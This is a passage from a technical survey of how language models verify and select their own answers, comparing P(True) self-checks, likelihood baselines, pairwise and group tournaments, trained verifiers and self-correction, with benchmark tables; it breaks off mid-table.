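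Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that an answer-based confidence score is least able to catch. For each of a set of trivia and science questions, they took a model's default answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, which gives the wrong answer 100% of the vote. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

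Averaged over four models and two question sets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.79 when wrong answers varied between samples and 0.66 when they were self-consistent. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.46, slightly below chance. The errors in answering and checking therefore overlap, but not completely. If P(True) had only reflected agreement among the samples, it would have done no better than semantic entropy on the self-consistent errors. Small classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations averaged 0.81, so the activations contain information about correctness that P(True) misses.

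The ranked loop can't make much use of this, though, because rejecting a self-consistent error leaves no other answer to return.

Reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more likely to agree with each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. That rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems. Reasoning also made errors rarer, with the average share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right falling from 37% to 14%.

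*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that errors the checker misses persist when the answering model and the checker share weaknesses, and warns that training on accepted answers would teach the model to repeat those errors.

*VeriHarness* (2026) argues the opposite, giving three reasons why a check by the same model can add information. Comparing several candidates can reveal a disagreement that is not visible in any single attempt. The checker can concentrate on one claim instead of solving the whole problem. It can also look up a source or redo a calculation. The first reason applies to the ranked loop if the prompt shows the other answers, and the second applies if the prompt directs the model to particular claims. Looking up a source goes beyond self-verification.

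### Tests on multiple-choice questions

Phalod compared P(True) with confidence scores that require no second call to the model, testing five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The program computed how likely each option's text was to follow the question, picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token and had the model check it. The models therefore did not write the answers they checked.

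The program turned the options' scores into probabilities and used the chosen option's probability as the confidence. *Average likelihood* scores each option by its log-probability per token, and *total likelihood* scores it by its total log-probability. A third baseline, in the appendix, is the entropy of the average-likelihood probabilities. The table shows the AUROCs with the default checking prompt.

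| Benchmark | Model | Average likelihood | Entropy | Self-check | Total likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.531 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.515 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
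| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.531 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The self-check beats average likelihood in six of the ten rows, but it beats total likelihood in only three, all on ARC-Challenge. Qwen-7B's gain over average likelihood on ARC-Challenge is 0.331, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.293 to 0.369. Its gain on TruthfulQA is 0.073 (0.020 to 0.129), but total likelihood does better than the self-check there and doesn't need a second call. TinyLlama's loss on TruthfulQA is 0.199 (0.128 to 0.273), which is also well beyond chance.

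The choice of baseline matters so much partly because averaging can hide a clear preference. Suppose two options have total log-probabilities of −10 and −15. Total likelihood gives the first option 99% of the probability. If both options are ten tokens long, the averages per token are −1 and −1.5, and the first option gets only 62%. If both are two tokens long, it gets 92%. Confidence based on average likelihood therefore depends on the options' length as well as the model's preference, so it is probably a poor guide for comparing questions.

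The entropy baseline starts from the same averages, so it has the same weakness. The self-check beats it in six of the ten rows, but we can infer little from that about the entropy of sampled answers, because Phalod didn't test that measure or token entropy. In Althoubi's tests, the entropy of eight sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model.

Comparing the self-check with total likelihood is also complicated because total likelihood sometimes picks a different option, and its AUROC is based on its own picks. When Qwen-7B answered only the 50% of ARC questions with the highest confidence, its error rate was 12.1% with the self-check and 14.8% with total likelihood. At 80%, total likelihood had the lower error rate, 23.5% against 27.1% for the self-check, despite its lower AUROC.

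The wording of the check made little difference on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, a prompt that presented the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, moving the check from worse than average likelihood to negligibly better. Better ranking didn't bring better calibration. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's gap between confidence and accuracy was larger with the self-check (0.239) than with average likelihood (0.166).

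Lucky guesses limit every score on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi supposes that a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest. A score based on the model's own output can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If the accuracy is a and the chance of guessing right is c, then

K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model answered only 28% of the ARC questions correctly. With four options per question, their ceiling is about 0.57, so a check had little knowledge to use.

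Qwen-7B was right 60.2% of the time, which puts its ceiling at 0.89, and its self-check reached 0.886. This result is suspiciously good, because agreement among samples stayed at least 0.094 below the ceiling in all 16 of Althoubi's multiple-choice comparisons. A likely explanation is that average likelihood favoured many of the wrong options because of their wording, and the model could then recognize them as wrong without having to find a flaw in its own reasoning. If so, the ceiling doesn't apply to this test, and the result overstates what a self-check would add when the model writes the answers itself.

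The study has other limits. Phalod tested only small models and left out the longer reasoning that the DeepSeek model normally writes. Each question also had only one answer to check, so Phalod measured how well P(True) separates right from wrong answers across questions, not how well it ranks the candidates for one question.

### Tests on answers that the model wrote

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested similar scores on short written answers from five models, ranging from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1. The questions came from TruthfulQA, the general exam collection MMLU and the medical collection MedMCQA. P(True) had a higher AUROC than total likelihood in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but beat average likelihood in only eight. Average likelihood beat total likelihood in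 12 of the 15, the reverse of the usual result in Phalod's tests.

On TruthfulQA, P(True) beat both baselines, average likelihood and total likelihood, for four of the five models. For GPT-4.1, its AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.527 for average likelihood and 0.479 for total likelihood. For GPT-OSS-120B, P(True)'s AUROC was close to 0.5 on all three question sets, while both likelihoods did much better. P(True) judged one answer per question and the likelihood methods chose from four samples, so these figures are not for identical answers.

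A second comparison in the same study avoids that problem and is closer to the ranked loop. Choosing among the same four candidates by highest self-check score was more accurate than choosing by highest average likelihood in 13 of the 15 combinations. The average gain was 1.5 points. The self-check prompt's criteria were "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", which are broader than correctness. The comparison also didn't include a majority vote, so the result shows only that a self-check can add something to likelihood.

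*Score × Decoder* directly tested several scores for ranking solutions to the same question. The base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B each wrote 100 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. One score was the model's verdict on its own solution, read from a single token. Others included average likelihood, total likelihood raised to the fourth power (which gives the same order as total likelihood), and a comparison of the solution's likelihood with and without extra reasoning in the prompt.

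The self-check ranked the candidates best on nearly every metric. It had the highest AUROC within questions for both models, and on problems where at most half of the candidates were correct, its top choice was right more often than any other method's. Across all problems, total likelihood was nearly as good as the self-check at putting a right answer near the top for the chat model, but not for the base model. The self-check's score was still far from a perfect guide to correctness, with an average correlation within a question of about 0.36 for the base model and 0.21 for the chat model.

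Some versions of the prompt put a countdown such as "50, 49, 48" before the verdict, in the hope that the extra tokens would let the model do hidden computation. The choice of filler changed the accuracy of the base model's top pick by about nine points but did not significantly change the AUROC.

### Why the results differ

Neither Phalod nor *Score × Decoder* isolated the individual differences between their tests, so any explanation of the contrast is an inference. Answer length probably explains part of it. Phalod's options were short, and the total likelihood of a short option can show quite directly which answer the model prefers. The mathematical solutions could run to thousands of tokens. At that length, total likelihood ranks short solutions and familiar wording higher whether or not the answer is right, so the self-check had an easier baseline to beat.

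Comparing candidates within a question also favours the self-check. When *Score × Decoder* pooled the candidates from all the problems, which is closer to Phalod's test, total likelihood was slightly ahead for the chat model. Its correlation with correctness was 0.493, compared with 0.472 to 0.479 for the self-checks. On problems where fewer than half of the candidates were right, the self-checks were ahead, at about 0.22 against 0.15. This suggests that much of total likelihood's strength in the pooled comparison came from being higher on easy problems. For the base model, the self-checks were ahead even in the pooled comparison, at 0.483 to 0.510 against 0.338.

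Mathematics may also suit self-checking because a written solution contains steps that the model can examine, whereas a misconception can look just as true on a second reading. Phalod interprets the gap between ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA similarly. But misconceptions can't be the whole explanation, since P(True) did well on TruthfulQA in most of Kapikiran and colleagues' tests.

The checking prompt in *Score × Decoder* probably helped as well, because it instructed the model to reject solutions that lacked a properly formatted final answer or kept repeating the same step. Such solutions usually count as wrong, yet repetitive text can have a high average likelihood. Some of the self-check's advantage may therefore come from spotting unfinished work, which a simple program could do without judging the mathematics.

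### Adding the check to the vote

Vote share was the best simple ordering in the entropy experiments, so the most useful test is whether a self-check improves on a vote. In *Score × Decoder*, a plain majority vote over 100 candidates was right on 69.8% of the problems. Weighting each vote by the base model's self-check raised this to 75.0–75.8%, depending on the prompt. This is the clearest sign that P(True) can add information beyond agreement among the candidates.

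With the chat model as the checker, the figure was about 87%, against the same 69.8% baseline. The chat model's own single answers were right 80.1% of the time, so the candidates it checked almost certainly came from the base model. The larger gain probably comes from a stronger model checking a weaker model's answers.

Althoubi's results are less encouraging. They cover seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain one 98.5% of the time. On benchmarks outside its training data, a learned combination of six scores separated right from wrong answers no better than agreement alone. At most one of the six was a self-check, so this is stronger evidence against adding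 more confidence scores than against P(True).

The base model in *Score × Decoder* also had more room to improve, since its single answers were right only 48.8% of the time, while Althoubi's models were right on 84% to 96% of the same kind of problem. On harder questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement and 0.19 with P(True). That test used GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, too few to establish which score was better.

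## Comparing candidates with each other and repeating the checks

In most of the self-checks described so far, the model judges one candidate once. A program can also show the model several candidates at once, or ask for many verdicts and combine them. Comparing candidates can expose an error that the model misses when it reads one alone. Combining repeated verdicts reduces the effect of chance variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

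### One candidate, a pair or a group

In a *lone check*, the model receives the question and one candidate, and gives a verdict or a rating, for instance from 1 to 10. In a *pairwise check*, it receives two candidates and rates both or picks the better one. A *group check* does the same with more candidates, often four. Lone ratings come from separate calls, so they are useful for ranking only if an 8 means the same in each call. Ratings given side by side depend less on a fixed scale.

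When a model rates candidates one at a time, the scores often cluster near the maximum. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When the same model rated each solution separately, it gave 12 of the 16 the maximum score, and the selected solution was too slow for large inputs. Comparing solutions in pairs revealed the difference in speed and led to a correct choice.

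Comparing candidates can also help the model locate errors. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) cites earlier findings that models often overlook errors but can recognize them when told where to look. If two solutions disagree, at least one contains an error, and the step where they diverge is a good place to look for it.

Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from the HMMT mathematics tournament. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers x, y and z. The answer is 1/576, but 576 also satisfies the equations. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions, of which 45 were right and 67 answered 576, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The wrong solutions assume that all three numbers are greater than 1, which is not a condition of the problem.

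The model rated one of these wrong solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 checks when the solution was presented alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 checks when it was presented in random groups of four. In one group that included both answers, the model wrote that a positive number can be less than 1 and confirmed that 1/576 works.

The benefit of comparison depends on which other candidates the model sees. When a wrong solution from this pool is shown with one other candidate chosen at random, that candidate is right 35% of the time. With three random candidates, at least one is right 73% of the time. If every candidate makes the same mistake, no disagreement between them points the model to it.

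When the model compares candidates, it may favour one because of its position in the prompt. Suppose two solutions both deserve a 7, but the model adds a point to the one listed first. Whichever solution is first then wins 8 to 7. Running both orders and averaging the scores gives each solution 7.5, but requires a second call. Tomihari and Ichikawa's method does this when it compares its top two candidates.

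Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) balance the positions without repeating any pair in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their program arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each one with the next, so every candidate appears once in first place and once in second. N candidates need only N comparisons. Each candidate meets a different opponent in each position, so the positions are balanced on average but not within each pair.

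### Many verdicts on every candidate

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi tested repeated self-checks on a large scale with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Their schedule has five steps:

1. Sample 200 candidates.
2. Ask for 50 separate yes-or-no verdicts on each. In every check, the model first rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, and then looks for errors.
3. Score each candidate by its share of yes verdicts.
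4. If the top three scores are within five percentage points of one another and the answers differ, compare those candidates in pairs, 100 times per pair.
5. Return the candidate that wins the most match-ups. If no tie-break was needed, return the one with the highest score.

The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. The LiveBench collections contain competition mathematics and logic puzzles. The vote used the same number of samples.

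| Benchmark | Questions | One attempt | Majority vote | Verdicts only | Verdicts and tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, judging each candidate on its own 50 times did slightly worse than a vote, but adding pairwise comparisons to break ties did slightly better than the vote. The three best candidates for a question had an average score of nearly 90%, so judging them separately hardly distinguished them. Each figure comes from a single run, so the seven-question gap on MATH is weak evidence, but the 22-question gain on LiveBench Reasoning is harder to attribute to chance.

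On one AIME problem, this schedule can pick out a rare right answer that the ranked loop would probably miss. Of the 200 candidates, 124 gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The model accepted the right solution in 98% of checks, the best-scoring wrong answer, 6, in 76%, and the most common answer, 1, in 36%. If the ranked loop checked each answer once, in order of vote share, and accepted it with these probabilities, it would return 601 less than 2% of the time, because it would almost always accept a wrong answer first.

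Zhao and colleagues also found that, among questions with at least one right candidate, the model picked a right answer more often as they sampled more candidates, even though it had more wrong ones to reject. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly argued. To reduce noise, they left out questions that the vote got right, so the trend applies to hard questions.

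Buvanesh and colleagues found the opposite trend with newer models and a different schedule. As the pool grew from 8 to 128 candidates, the gap between V1's accuracy and pass@N widened from about 5 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench programming problems, and from about 6 to 11 on HMMT. A larger pool therefore doesn't reliably make selection easier.

At about 13,000 tokens per check, giving 200 candidates 50 verdicts each takes 130 million output tokens, or about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten verdicts reduces the cost to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduces it to $12, but checking then loses most of its advantage over voting on two benchmarks. It got 456 MATH questions right, compared with 460 for voting, and 119 LiveBench Math questions, compared with 118.

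### Choosing the next comparison

Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 checks, which is 120 for 16 candidates and 8,128 for 128. Singh and colleagues reduce the number with a method based on the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. In each match, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the match counts with weight

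w = max(|r₁ − r₂|/9, τ),

where r₁ and r₂ are the ratings and τ is a small minimum. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. If it wins one match 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86.

In the first phase of the tournament, the program pairs candidates at random so that each has at least one match, then gives extra matches to those with too few, against opponents with similar scores. In the second phase, it repeatedly sorts the candidates by score and pairs close neighbours that haven't met. It pairs neighbours because a close match can change the ranking, while a match between a strong and a weak candidate has a predictable result.

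With 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, the tournament raised accuracy on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, to 73.3%, from 66.1% when the model rated each candidate alone. Extra calls don't fully explain the advantage, because the tournament also did better when both methods used 64 calls in total for sampling and checking. With that budget, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with the tournament and 33% when it rated candidates alone.

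Kwok and colleagues propose a *pivot tournament*, which compares every candidate with a few strong ones:

1. Compare neighbours in the random circle described above.
2. Choose the k candidates with the best average results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. Return the candidate with the best average result over all its comparisons.

This takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 candidates and three pivots, the maximum is 74, whereas comparing all pairs takes 190.

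The method also averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one, instead of taking the most likely rating. If the model gives 4 a probability of 40% and 5 a probability of 60%, the rating is 4.6. This avoids most ties, which made up 26.7% of comparisons with ordinary ratings. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a right and a wrong database query 100 times. With ordinary ratings on a five-point scale, the right query scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. Settling those ties by coin flips would have given about 56 correct choices. With averaged ratings on a 20-point scale, the right query scored higher 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

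Using a tournament mattered much more than which kind was used. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 20 candidates per task. The comparison counts are totals for the whole benchmark.

| Method | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, best result | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| Pivot tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
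| Pivot tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| All pairs | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The first 1,400 comparisons added 12 points, and the next 11,700 added less than three. The pivot tournament's best result is 1.3 points above V1's best, or about one task. In Kwok and colleagues' main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked other models' work, so their headline results don't measure self-verification.

Tomihari and Ichikawa tested the pivot tournament as a self-check, using it as a baseline for their own method. With pools of three or five candidates, the tournament beat the first candidate in 11 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in three. Most of the gains were below three points.

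Their own method, which judges each candidate item by item, picks the next item to recheck by the highest value of

A = I × H × D / κ.

I indicates whether the item could change the verdict that the candidate does or doesn't meet all its requirements. H is the entropy of the current judgement, D is larger for candidates close to being selected, and κ is the amount of resources the check is expected to use. Suppose two items have the same I and D, and the model is 60% sure that one is satisfied and 95% sure of the other, so their entropies are 0.97 and 0.29 bits. If both checks use the same resources, the less certain item is checked first. If its check uses four times as much, its value drops to 0.24, below the other item's 0.29, so the other item is checked first.

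Here entropy measures uncertainty about a verdict, not about an answer. If the model is confidently wrong about an item, the entropy is low and the rule is unlikely to select it for another check. The complete method beat the pivot tournament in nine of the 16 combinations, tied in four and lost in three. Because the method also rewrites candidates, these results don't show how much the rule itself contributes.

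Descending order uses much less information than these schedules, because it fixes the sequence before the model gives any verdict and stops at the first acceptance. A tournament uses earlier verdicts to choose later checks and continues until its budget runs out. Descending order therefore suits a checker whose single verdicts are reliable, while a tournament suits one that is noisy but better at comparing candidates than at judging them one at a time. V1 starts every candidate with the same score, so it doesn't use the confidence ranking.

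For questions with short answers, grouping candidates by answer removes much of the need for a tournament. The ten candidates in the running example form 45 pairs, but their three distinct answers form only three pairs, so the program can compare every pair of answers. Tournaments are more useful when the candidates are programs or proofs, since nearly every candidate is different.

### Errors that repetition makes permanent

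Buvanesh and colleagues explain why more checking stops helping. They measure *ranking error*: among all pairs of one right and one wrong candidate for the same question, the share in which the wrong one scores at least as high. Without ties, this equals 1 minus the AUROC within the question. A tie counts as an error, although a random choice between tied candidates would be right half the time.

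Scores vary between runs, so each pair has a probability p of being ranked wrongly. Buvanesh and colleagues split it into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the *squared bias*, which is high when the model consistently prefers the wrong candidate. The second is the *variance*, which is highest at p = 0.5, when the order changes most often, and zero when the order is always the same, whether right or wrong. The expected ranking error is the average of p over all pairs.

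Suppose a single verdict is wrong with probability 0.7 for one pair of candidates and 0.3 for another. The program collects several independent verdicts on each pair and uses the majority verdict.

| Verdicts | First pair: p | Squared bias | Variance | Second pair: p | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
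| 25 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The variance falls equally for both pairs, but the first ends up almost always ranked wrongly and the second almost always correctly. Their average ranking error stays at 0.5, so 25 verdicts are no better than one across both. Averaging ratings has a similar effect, because the candidate with the higher expected rating eventually wins. Repetition reduces the total error only if it helps more pairs than it harms.

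Zhao and colleagues saw both effects when they tested two OpenAI models from 2024 on difficult pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, taken from their experiments with Gemini. GPT-4o picked the right solution 43.2% of the time with one attempt, but only 35.4% of the time when its answer was the most common of five verdicts. The same change raised o1-preview's accuracy from 84.5% to 92%. It therefore makes sense to test whether a single check beats chance on questions with known answers before using repeated checks.

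### Scoring random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues propose a simple schedule called SCORPIO:

1. Shuffle the N candidates and divide them into groups of K.
2. Show the model one group at a time and have it rate every candidate in the group from 1 to 10.
3. Repeat with new random groups until there have been M rounds.
4. Average each candidate's M ratings and return the candidate with the highest average.

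This takes MN/K calls. With 128 candidates in groups of four, a round takes 32 calls instead of the 128 needed to rate each candidate alone, although each prompt is longer. Shuffling also moves candidates between positions, so any preference for one position should even out over many rounds.

The SCORPIO experiments used 128 candidates per question from Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, and each model judged its own candidates. The tasks were HMMT problems, 131 LiveCodeBench problems and 100 Reasoning Gym puzzles. The budget for checking was equivalent to three rounds of rating candidates individually, and the results are averages of 20 runs.

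On the mathematics problems and puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better of V1 and lone rating, and it matched that method's peak with 17% to 41% less total compute. On code, all three methods reached similar peaks. In a separate comparison using GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO's peak was 8 points above the pivot tournament's on HMMT, and on code it reached the same accuracy with two thirds of the compute. The main comparison didn't include a majority vote, so the gains on mathematics and puzzles don't show how much group checks add to vote share.

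Even so, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the variance and estimate that bias's share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds, though the exact range depends on the curve they fitted.

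Averaging more ratings reduces bias at first, because it corrects cases where noise in a few ratings puts a wrong candidate above a right one with a slightly higher expected rating. The remaining bias comes from pairs where the wrong candidate has the higher expected rating.

Group size affects both parts of the error, bias and variance. Rating candidates one at a time produced more bias than rating them in groups, and larger groups reduced variance faster because each call rated more candidates. But on code, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because eight programs are hard to compare in one prompt. Buvanesh and colleagues therefore chose groups of four.

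They also compared V1, which pairs close matches, with SCORPIO using random pairs. The random pairs reduced variance faster, probably because close matches are harder to judge consistently. V1 had less bias on code but more on HMMT, and at higher budgets SCORPIO's total error was similar or lower. Singh and colleagues had found close matches better on the same 131 coding problems, with 76.3% accuracy against 72.5% for random pairs. But that gap is only five problems, and they used 16 candidates instead of 128, so neither way of pairing is clearly better.

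Larger models also have this lasting bias. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

Changing the judge helped more than repeating the checks. When GPT-OSS-20B rated Qwen3.5-4B's candidates instead of Qwen rating its own, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on code. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, so the gain isn't only due to avoiding self-preference. A model can also make different mistakes without being better overall. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had about the same bias as Qwen on code but disagreed with it on 13.9% of right–wrong pairs.

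Group checks can also replace confidence scores for deciding which unfinished solutions to continue. Buvanesh and colleagues paused each solution every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, and dropped the lowest-rated quarter. They compared this with the token-confidence method of Fu and colleagues, using roughly equal compute. With GPT-OSS-20B, the two methods had similar peak accuracy on AIME 2024, but group checks were at least 10 points better on code. Token confidence takes almost no extra computation, so it is still a good option where it works equally well.

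### What a written check costs

Checking an answer by writing out reasoning can take as much computation as generating a new solution. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compare such checks with a *discriminative verifier*, a model trained to read a solution and output a score without writing anything. They used solutions already known to be right or wrong to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score the right ones higher. This verifier judges another model's work, so it is an alternative to self-verification.

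The table shows the computation and time needed to sample 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and check them. A specialized checker trained from the same model produces the written checks. The computation figures are for one check per solution, but the time for written checks is for two checks per solution, measured on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Step | Arithmetic operations | Time |
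|---|---|---|
| Sampling 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the small model | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| Written checks | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Scoring with the small model adds 2% to the computation used for sampling, while one round of written checks adds more than 150%. Much of the difference arises because a model has to write a check one token at a time but can read a finished solution in a single pass.

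The low-compute scores were not good enough to replace a majority vote. On AIME 2025, the highest-scoring of 32 solutions was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the vote. Choosing by highest score was also less accurate than the vote on AIME 2024 and LiveBench Math, and only slightly more accurate on GPQA. Adding up the scores for each answer and choosing the answer with the highest total raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 68.8%, and this weighted vote beat the plain one on all four benchmarks.

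A second way of combining them worked about as well. It gives each answer its average score minus a penalty for rarity,

0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of candidates with that answer. In the running example, the penalties are 0.19 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.38 for C, so C needs an average score at least 0.19 higher than A's to win. The penalty guards against the problem seen earlier with average self-certainty, where a rare answer could win with one lucky score.

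Written checks did better at large budgets, once extra samples added little accuracy. On AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues found that this advantage began at about 22.5 minutes per problem, with two written checks per solution. Below that, sampling more solutions and scoring them with little compute gave higher accuracy.

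## When reviewing an answer makes it worse

Self-correction can reach an answer that none of the candidates contains, but every review of a right answer risks a harmful flip.

### Repairs against harmful flips

Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. Repairs add (1 − a)r to accuracy and harmful flips take away ah, so accuracy changes by

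(1 − a)r − ah.

Suppose review corrects 30% of wrong answers (r = 0.3) and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones (h = 0.05). If half of the answers start out right, corrections add 15 percentage points to accuracy and harmful changes remove 2.5, for a gain of 12.5 points. If 90% start out right, corrections add 3 points and harmful changes remove 4.5, for a loss of 1.5 points. The model reviews equally well in both cases, but accuracy falls in the second because there are nine right answers for every wrong one.

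Review therefore raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that this requirement grows quickly as initial accuracy rises. The ratio a/(1 − a) is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a review that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it damaged more than one right answer in 19.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and harmful flips for 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about inferring causes from correlations). Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The table shows four combinations.

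| Model | Benchmark | Right before review | Repair rate | Harmful-flip rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but it still gained 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers. If 90% of its answers had been right at the start, it would have lost almost 14 points at the same two rates.

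The smaller model's initial accuracy is suspiciously low, though. Kang and colleagues found that its most self-certain candidate was right 88.90% of the time on the same benchmark. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes how a review can seem to correct reasoning when it only makes the answer readable. For example, the first attempt may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, or the review prompt may lead to a longer derivation. Some of the 25.5-point gain may have come from this.

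A program can also repeat the review. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) recommends another round only if r/h exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the current accuracy. If r and h stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches r/(r + h), and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − r − h. With r = 0.3 and h = 0.05, the limit is 85.7%. A model that starts at 50% reaches 62.5% and then 70.6%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) derives a formula of the same form. In practice r probably falls from round to round, because the first review repairs the easiest errors.

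### Reviewing without an answer key

Early results made self-correction look promising. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model criticizes its output and then revises it. This raised GPT-4's score for dialogue responses from 25.4 to 74.6, according to the original results reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), though reasoning tasks improved less. Other methods also seemed to improve reasoning, by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

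Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the reasoning gains depended on an answer key. The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, and then answers again given that feedback, for up to two rounds. If the program has the key, it stops as soon as the answer is right; otherwise the model has to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. HotpotQA, the third benchmark, asks questions that require combining several facts.

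| Model | Benchmark | First answer | With answer key | Two rounds without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
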